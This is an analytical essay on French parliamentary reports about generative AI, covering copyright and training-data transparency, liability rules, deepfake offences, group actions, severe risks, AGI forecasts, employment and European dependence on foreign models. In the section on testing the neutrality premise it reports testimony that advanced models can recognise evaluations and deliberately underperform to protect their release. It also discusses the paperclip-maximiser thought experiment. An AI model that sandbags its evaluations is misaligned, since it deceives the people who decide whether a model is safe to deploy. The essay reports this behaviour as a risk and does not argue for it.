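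The second comparison is a weak basis for setting a rate, since the price of oil is unrelated to how much a novel improves a chatbot. A levy on turnover would also charge companies that had already paid for licences, but it would raise money without authors having to prove anything first.

Distributing the money fairly is harder. Lorphelin wanted each author's share to reflect how useful the work had been to the model, which current sales do not show. He thought tests might measure this even without the developer's help. For example, a tester could ask a model for a poem beginning "Maître Corbeau" and measure how closely the result resembles La Fontaine's fable. He admitted that nobody had shown such tests would produce a distribution authors would accept.

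Lorphelin also set out the developers' case. The developers argued that authors have no claim on a work that does not resemble theirs, and that machines, like people, should be free to learn from existing styles. They cited Google's scanning of books, which American courts had accepted as fair use, and warned that publishing details of the training data would be costly and expose trade secrets.

Bensamoun, a law professor who had represented culture and the media on the government's AI commission, put transparency first when she presented its proposals to the Culture and Education Committee on 20 March 2024. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission des affaires culturelles et de l’éducation* (2024), she told deputies that developers had demonstrably used works without permission or payment. Rightsholders could do little about this without knowing what was in the training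 data, so she asked the deputies to ensure that the AI Act's transparency duty took effect. Her commission also proposed a technical platform that would connect developers with holders of out-of-copyright material, such as the national library, and could host negotiations over protected works.

The duty to summarise training data turned out weaker than she had hoped. *L’instauration d’une présomption d’utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d’intelligence artificielle* (Maurel, 2026) describes the Commission's July 2025 template for these public summaries. Large developers must list only the top 10% of the internet domains they copied from, ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A novelist whose book came from a site below the cutoff will not find that site in the summary, and even for listed domains, the summary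 does not show which works the developer took.

The other protection is the opt-out. A 2019 EU directive lets companies copy works for automated analysis, even for profit, if they have lawful access and the rightsholder has not objected. Sacem, the French music rights society, objected for its whole repertoire in October 2023. But rightsholders have no common technical standard for objecting and no practical way to check whether developers comply. Bensamoun told the Assembly's later mission on AI and culture that the opt-out was a "sweet dream". The mission published its report, Chudeau and Calvez (2026), *Création, diffusion et acquisition des connaissances*, in July 2026.

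She has also questioned whether the 2019 exception covers AI training at all. International copyright law allows exceptions only in special cases that neither interfere with the normal sale of a work nor unjustifiably harm its author. She doubts that copying on such a scale, for products that may compete with the originals, can meet these conditions. A Hungarian court has asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether the exception covers training a chatbot on press articles. The ruling could come in early 2027.

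Meta sent two representatives to the mission, but the report records nothing they said about copyright. (The "France Meta" that contributed to Lorphelin's paper appears to be a separate body.) In an American lawsuit over books, the company argued that training was fair use because the model learned from the texts without replacing them. A federal judge ruled for Meta in June 2025, but stressed that the authors had brought too little evidence of harm to their market. The following month, Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which has a chapter on copyright. It said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. French publishers' and authors' associations had sued the company in Paris in March 2025.

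None of the mission's 33 recommendations took up Lorphelin's levy. A later bill, which the Senate passed and the Assembly's culture committee approved unchanged, deals with proof instead. In a civil case, if some evidence made it plausible that an AI company had used a protected work, the court would presume that it had, and the company could then try to prove otherwise. Such evidence could include a model's ability to reproduce long passages of the work. According to Maurel, the committee's rapporteur, AI companies object that they cannot trace one work among billions of items and that the bill would encourage lawsuits. He replied that companies are responsible for knowing their own data, and that the threat of a lawsuit would push them to buy licences.

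The Conseil d'État found the bill compatible with EU law and the constitution. It pointed out that the presumption concerns use, not infringement. An author who benefits from it must still persuade the court that the use was unlawful, and that question is before the Court of Justice.

### Liability, deepfakes and group actions

Pradal and Rambaud wanted to shift the burden of proof for other kinds of damage as well. They took the idea from a directive on AI liability that the Commission had proposed in September 2022. It would have worked as follows:

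1. A victim asks a court to make the provider or user of a high-risk system disclose relevant evidence.
2. If the defendant disobeys the order, the court may presume that it was at fault.
3. If fault is established and a link with the damage is reasonably likely, the court presumes that the fault caused the damage.

The defendant could contest both presumptions. The rapporteurs rejected liability without fault because they thought it would hold back innovation. They called for a lighter burden of proof for victims in Recommendation 29 and suggested that France legislate alone if the EU was too slow. The Commission limited disclosure orders to high-risk systems, which would exclude many ordinary chatbots, but the rapporteurs wanted judges to be able to question the maker of any generative system.

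The employers' federation Medef told them it had heard nothing more of the directive. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Part of the idea survives in the EU's new product liability directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. The new directive treats software as a product and lets courts presume that a product was defective if its maker refuses to disclose evidence. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not damage to reputation. The Norwegian man could use it only if he had suffered medically recognised psychological harm. Otherwise he would have to rely on national law or the GDPR, which gives a right to compensation for unlawful data processing.

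Recommendation 24 was to punish people who make deepfakes without the consent of the person shown. The criminal code already covered deceptive montages, but the rapporteurs doubted that every AI-generated image counted as one. They were surprised that the justice ministry's criminal affairs directorate saw no gap in the law. Parliament added AI-generated images and speech to the offence in the digital space law of 21 May 2024. Publishing them online carries up to two years in prison and a €45,000 fine. The offence is narrower than the recommendation because it does not apply to content that is obviously artificial or labelled as such. The law also created a separate offence for sexual deepfakes, without this exception.

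Recommendation 31 concerned group actions, in which one claimant sues on behalf of many people. The existing procedure for personal data was open to few organisations and covered only individuals. It was limited to the handling of personal data, and it was unclear whether victims could use it against the provider of an AI system. A law of 30 April 2025 replaced the separate procedures with a general one. Approved associations can now sue over any breach of a professional's legal or contractual duties, and both individuals and companies can claim for any kind of damage. People might be able to sue together over different stories a chatbot has invented about them, if they can trace the errors to the same breach.

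The mission deserves little credit for either law. Its proposal on deepfakes was to support an amendment already before Parliament, and the Assembly had unanimously passed a bill on group actions in March 2023, two months before the mission was created. France has not adopted a general rule on the burden of proof for AI, although the rapporteurs had urged it to act without waiting for the EU.

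## Severe risks, jobs and dependence on foreign models

Pradal and Rambaud wanted judges to be able to question the maker of any generative AI system, as well as the person who used it. This is in tension with their premise that generative AI is neutral and only its use matters, since makers would then rarely be at fault.

### Testing the neutrality premise

A simple test is to keep the use the same and change the model. If the harm changes, use cannot be its only cause.

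Models can hallucinate, producing plausible but false answers such as the invented biographies. Pradal and Rambaud point out that developers build a model to always produce an answer. The model then continues from its own wrong text, so a partly false answer can gradually become entirely false.

Someone who asks two chatbots the same honest question may get a true answer from one and a made-up one from the other. The harm therefore depends partly on the chatbot, although the rapporteurs had claimed that only use matters. They could reply that the harm still depends on whether the person believes the answer, and they do warn against using a chatbot as a search engine, but this doesn't show that use is the only factor.

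Bias in models can also have effects that users don't intend. The rapporteurs feared that models trained on foreign texts might weaken French principles such as *laïcité*, the French form of secularism. This could happen even when a pupil only asks a chatbot for help with an essay.

Another example comes from a hearing on 2 April 2026, minuted in OPECST's *Où va l’IA ?* (2026). Arthur Grimonpont, head of advocacy at the Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety centre, told members that advanced models can recognise a test and deliberately underperform if a high score might jeopardise their release. He said researchers had observed this at least in experiments. Experiments reveal little about how often it happens in ordinary use, but no user asks for it, and it could mislead the people who decide whether a model is safe to sell.

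### "Catastrophism"

The mission's chapter on risks opens with alarmist predictions: massive cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of public opinion, terrorist attacks, millions of lost jobs and general cultural impoverishment. The rapporteurs declined to fall into this "catastrophism" and turned to risks that were already visible, but gave no reason for thinking the predictions wrong. All the predictions involve people using AI as a tool, so the possibility that developers might lose control of a system is not even among those the rapporteurs rejected.

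Two years later, Grimonpont described several items on that list to OPECST as present dangers. He named four risks that count as systemic under the AI Act: manipulation of information, biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the worrying tendencies of the most advanced models. He said that general-purpose models had recently reached an advanced level in virology and laboratory biology, and that biosecurity experts estimated AI had already made a man-made pandemic five times as likely.

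That figure is a forecast, and a fivefold increase is hard to interpret without the original probability. Grimonpont also represents an organisation that campaigns for stricter rules. Even so, the mission had treated these dangers as claims about future generations of AI, and by 2026 parliamentarians were hearing that models already on the market posed them.

### OPECST on general AI and human extinction

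In July 2023, the governing bureaus of both houses asked OPECST to study new developments in AI. The rapporteurs, who at first included Huguette Tiegna, heard witnesses such as the web entrepreneur Tariq Krim, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, and Arno Amabile and Cyprien Canivenc, the general rapporteurs of the government's AI commission. The French embassy in China also sent answers.

*ChatGPT, et après ?* (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024), dated 28 November 2024, covers far more than the Law Committee's report. It explains the technology from the 1940s onwards and compares France's strategy with nearly twenty others. It uses the abbreviation IAG for *general* AI, a hypothetical system that would surpass human abilities, whereas in the mission's report IAG means generative AI.

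They consider general AI possible but uncertain, and an existential risk to humanity less likely still. The reasoning is sound if the danger can come only from general AI:

probability of catastrophe = probability of general AI × probability of catastrophe if it arrives

Illustrative values of 50% and 10% give a result of 5%, and no government would ignore a 5% chance of human extinction. The formula also leaves out routes to extinction that do not need general AI, such as a pathogen designed with the help of a narrower system.

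The rapporteurs divide opinion into three camps. Techno-pessimists see an existential risk and call for a moratorium or for merging humans with machines. Moderate pessimists see a threat that prevention can deal with, while techno-optimists see no threat and want development to continue under pragmatic rules. The rapporteurs cite Elon Musk as an example of those who fear general AI. LeCun, by contrast, thought current AI was very far from general AI because it lacked common sense and real autonomy.

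Sabatou and colleagues also called the scientific basis for general AI fragile, in particular the scaling laws. These are regularities that researchers have measured when training larger and larger models. In a simple form:

error ≈ a × C^(−b)

C is the amount of computation, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to their results. If b is 0.05, close to an early estimate for language models, ten times more computation reduces the error by about 11%. This is the error in predicting the next word, so the law does not predict which abilities a model will gain or when. It also does not guarantee that the trend will continue.

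At the 2026 hearing, Sabatou recalled conflicting predictions from two leading researchers. LeCun had said that developers would eventually reach a hard limit and that there would be much less progress in the coming years, while Yoshua Bengio had thought that general AI could arrive very soon.

LeCun's forecast has failed so far. Patrick Pérez, who directs the Paris laboratory Kyutai, told OPECST that language models had gone from primary-school to university level in some fields in one year. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau of Inria, the national computer science institute, said that in mathematics they had gone from student to researcher. Some of his colleagues reported that proofs that would have taken them weeks now took hours. According to Grimonpont, the length of tasks that models could complete fairly reliably had grown from a few minutes to several hours in two years. This also weakens LeCun's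 point about autonomy. Pérez attributed much of the progress to techniques that let models split a problem into steps and use outside tools. The scaling laws might therefore have been as fragile as the rapporteurs believed, even though the plateau has not appeared.

Bengio's expectation looks better, though researchers disagree about what would count as general AI. Laurent Simon, a professor at Bordeaux, objected at the same hearing that the models did not reason at all, since some systems reach correct conclusions through false steps. His objection is a good argument for checking their work with formal proofs, as he recommended, but their results are still real.

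Narassiguin said existential risks remained very present, but attention had shifted from them to the everyday uses of AI. Stéphane Piednoir, OPECST's president, recalled a video about a paperclip factory that had struck members when they examined the 2024 report. It draws on a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips pursues this goal even though this harms everyone. Raja Chatila, a roboticist on OPECST's scientific council, said the video showed what a stupid AI could do, and Piednoir agreed it was a caricature. But the AI in the thought experiment is foolish only in its goal, and it is dangerous because it is very good at achieving that goal.

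### The eighteen recommendations

Five of OPECST's recommendations were for the AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025:

- Treat AI as a subject that cuts across many fields, and stop looking only at its risks. The rapporteurs wanted education and digital sovereignty on the agenda.
- Put world governance of AI under one organisation, the United Nations.
- Base global rules on the work of the OECD and the EU, and cover every stage from chips to applications.
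- Announce a European programme with at least France, Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and Spain.
- Give a deputy and a senator seats on the summit's steering committee.

The other thirteen recommendations concern France. The rapporteurs called for an independent French or European industry, a national policy with real objectives and leadership, and training for pupils, workers and the public. They also wanted a national dialogue between employers and unions, regional networks, more public research and a stronger role in technical standards. They recommended resuming Confiance.ai, a programme on trustworthy industrial AI that had cost €3.75 million a year. The last three recommendations cover French-language cultural data, copyright reform and regular monitoring by OPECST.

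Sabatou and colleagues chose the UN because they had counted about ten governance projects and considered the UN the only fully legitimate organisation. But that legitimacy does not give the UN power over the countries that build the largest models. Asma Mhalla had told deputies that May that she did not see why the United States and China would accept more than general guidelines on autonomous weapons, and the same doubt applies to UN governance of AI.

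In 2026, Grimonpont proposed a narrower and stricter measure, a binding treaty inspired by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that would ban uses and capabilities of AI that create unacceptable risks across borders. This too would need American and Chinese consent, but governments would at least know what they were agreeing to.

### What the witnesses expected for jobs

The experts who spoke to the Law Committee mission all agreed that new jobs would replace those lost, as in earlier waves of innovation. They pointed to growing demand for data scientists, AI engineers and specialists in AI ethics. At the first hearing, Alain Goudey argued that generative AI was more likely to change the skills a job required than to eliminate the job, and that people without training risked becoming unemployable.

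Demand for a few new specialists does not indicate how many other jobs will disappear. Goudey's distinction also means little to someone who loses a job to a better-trained colleague. Pradal and Rambaud were more cautious than their witnesses. They noted that the productivity gains from computers took one or two decades to appear in the statistics, and wrote that politicians would decide whether the gains from AI led to job cuts or freed people for more important work. They said the short-term fears were not unfounded, but treated training and retraining as outside their remit.

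OPECST heard firmer evidence on 26 March 2024 from the economist Philippe Aghion and from Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure. Their AI commission had heard more than 600 people. In the minutes, *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024), Aghion describes a study of a large sample of French companies over three or four years. Companies that adopted AI created more jobs than they cut, because higher productivity helped them grow. But jobs in administration or marketing seemed to fall where companies used AI for that work. Aghion expected neither mass unemployment nor automatically faster growth.

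As he presented it, the finding does not show what happened to competitors. An insurer that adopts AI might win customers and hire 20 people, while a rival without AI loses those customers and cuts 30 jobs. The industry would then have ten fewer jobs overall. Companies that were already growing may also be more likely to adopt AI. The study had three or four years of hindsight in early 2024, so it mostly concerned the AI that existed before ChatGPT.

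Mhalla and Charles Thibout, a political scientist, disagreed about jobs at the Foreign Affairs Committee's round table on 15 May 2024 (Assemblée nationale, *Les enjeux internationaux de l’intelligence artificielle*, 2024). Thibout feared a social catastrophe and said the International Monetary Fund had forecast net losses of 60% of American and 70% of British jobs. Mhalla replied that automation in Germany and Japan in the 1970s and 1980s had not caused mass unemployment, and cited an International Labour Organization figure of a 5% net loss.

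Both misread their figures. The IMF's percentages were for jobs *exposed* to AI, and it expected about half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies to benefit. The ILO's 5% was the share of jobs in rich countries that AI might automate, before counting any new ones. These errors do not affect the point made by the chair, Jean-Louis Bourlanges, that past changes might not have destroyed many jobs but the pace could still increase.

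Mass unemployment had not arrived by April 2026, as the optimists had predicted, but it was too early to judge because only 26% of small and medium-sized French companies used AI, up 13 points from a year earlier. Alexis Bacot, an official at the economy ministry, cited an estimate by Aghion and his colleague Simon Bunel that AI would add 0.7 points a year to growth for ten years. In 2024 Aghion had suggested about one point, by analogy with earlier technologies. The difference is modest, since after ten years the economy would be about 7% larger than it would be without AI, rather than about 10%.

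Trouble appeared first in computing jobs, the ones the mission's experts had been most confident about. Gerbeau told OPECST that some senior developers hardly wrote code any more. He also cited a late-2025 US Federal Reserve report on how AI was affecting the recruitment of young programmers. Goudey's remedy was training, but only 21% of French employees had received it by December 2025, according to an Ipsos survey quoted at the hearing. Training content also dates quickly. Grimonpont noted that two years earlier everyone had talked about prompt engineering, the craft of writing instructions for a model, but nobody did any more.

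### States, technology firms and war

Mhalla and Thibout agreed that AI was a matter of power between states, especially the United States and China. Thibout stressed AI's military origins. In the 1940s, the mathematician Norbert Wiener worked on a system to predict the path of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns, and from the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency funded the main American AI laboratories. Thibout concluded that private innovation in AI rests on decades of public funding, and that the idea of the United States as a free-market success is a myth.

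Mhalla described the American and Chinese technology giants as political and military actors in their own right, citing the role of Starlink, Palantir, Microsoft and others in Ukraine. She also mentioned Lavender and Habsora, programs that Israel used to select targets in Gaza. She said such systems revive the old hope of surgical strikes but can become weapons of mass destruction if commanders accept enough civilian deaths.

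She thought that governments would probably act on autonomous weapons only after an accident and a public scandal. She also wondered whether France had put itself at a disadvantage in 2021 by saying that it would neither make nor use fully autonomous lethal weapons. Thibout answered that humanitarian law already requires attacks to be proportionate and to distinguish soldiers from civilians. The law does not settle whether the operator, the commander or the politician who authorised the weapon is responsible for a machine's decision.

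They disagreed most sharply over whether France could rely on American companies. Mhalla advised against demonising them and said France should protect its most sensitive data and work with the companies where interests coincided. She mentioned a Google cloud service designed to keep running in France even if relations with Washington broke down.

Thibout doubted that these companies could separate themselves from their government or defy it for long. In 2018 Google gave up a Pentagon contract on image recognition for drones, under pressure from its staff, and in the same month signed a partnership with a Beijing university that has links to the Chinese military. American defence leaders all but accused it of treason, and the large companies then realigned with Washington. His example is persuasive about political pressure, but it does not show that a technically disconnected service would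 fail in a crisis. Such a service would still need updates and spare parts, however.

### An "Airbus" of generative AI?

In response to this dependence, the mission recommended a European "Airbus" of generative AI (Recommendation 8). Airbus began in 1970 as a Franco-German venture with government support and eventually overtook Boeing. The analogy holds only if countries too small to compete alone can do so together.

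Amabile and Canivenc told OPECST that AI companies become more efficient as they grow, and that France has neither a continent-sized market with one language nor investors on the American scale. Aghion added that without major investment, France risked having no AI companies of its own and seeing its other industries become less competitive. His commission proposed €5 billion of public money a year for five years, compared with a total of €3 billion over the previous eight.

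According to OPECST's report, the French public supercomputer Jean Zay was due to have 1,456 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2024, while Musk's company xAI already had 100,000, almost seventy times as many. Sabatou and colleagues still wanted a French or European industry covering every stage of production. They did not expect it to rival the Americans or the Chinese, but argued that a good AI at home was better than a very good one abroad. They also doubted that the state would find the money Aghion's commission wanted.

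Thibout objected by pointing to Quaero, a European search engine that President Chirac launched in 2006 to compete with Google and that failed badly. Google's founders had built on decades of research at Stanford, funded by the National Science Foundation, the defence department and industry. Thibout said Europe could not create such a foundation quickly. But his account of American success suggests that steady public funding might work over several decades, so his objection is stronger against a single grand project than against a long programme.

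Airbus also had the advantage that an airliner can sell for decades, whereas an AI model may be outdated within a year.

Mhalla preferred to identify a few areas where France could become indispensable. The example of the Dutch company ASML suggests that such a position brings influence, but not necessarily independence. ASML makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and the whole industry needs them, yet the United States was able to block exports of the most sophisticated ones to China.

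In 2026 the dependence looked more concrete. Françoise Soulié of Hub France IA, an association that promotes AI in business, told OPECST that large French companies now assessed which of their systems would stop working if someone in the White House cut off access. Another witness recalled that businesses were using Sora, OpenAI's video generator, when it disappeared. The Assembly's inquiry committee on digital dependence was also examining the subject that spring.

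Matching American spending had become even less plausible. Grimonpont said the four largest American AI companies planned to invest $650 billion in infrastructure that year, more than a hundred times what Aghion's commission had requested per year. He thought Europe should set the world's standards instead. Several scientists recommended smaller, more economical models. Gerbeau said one French robotics team hoped to cut computing costs a hundredfold by using ordinary processors.

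Sabatou asked whether economical AI was just an excuse for Europe's lack of money. The scientists denied it and gave good examples from robotics and telephones. But Simon conceded that a model needs vast amounts of text to learn a language, and that this stage cannot be economical. Developers can then shrink and specialise the model. A French company that starts from an American or Chinese model can therefore run its own version cheaply, but it still depends on someone else to train the next model.
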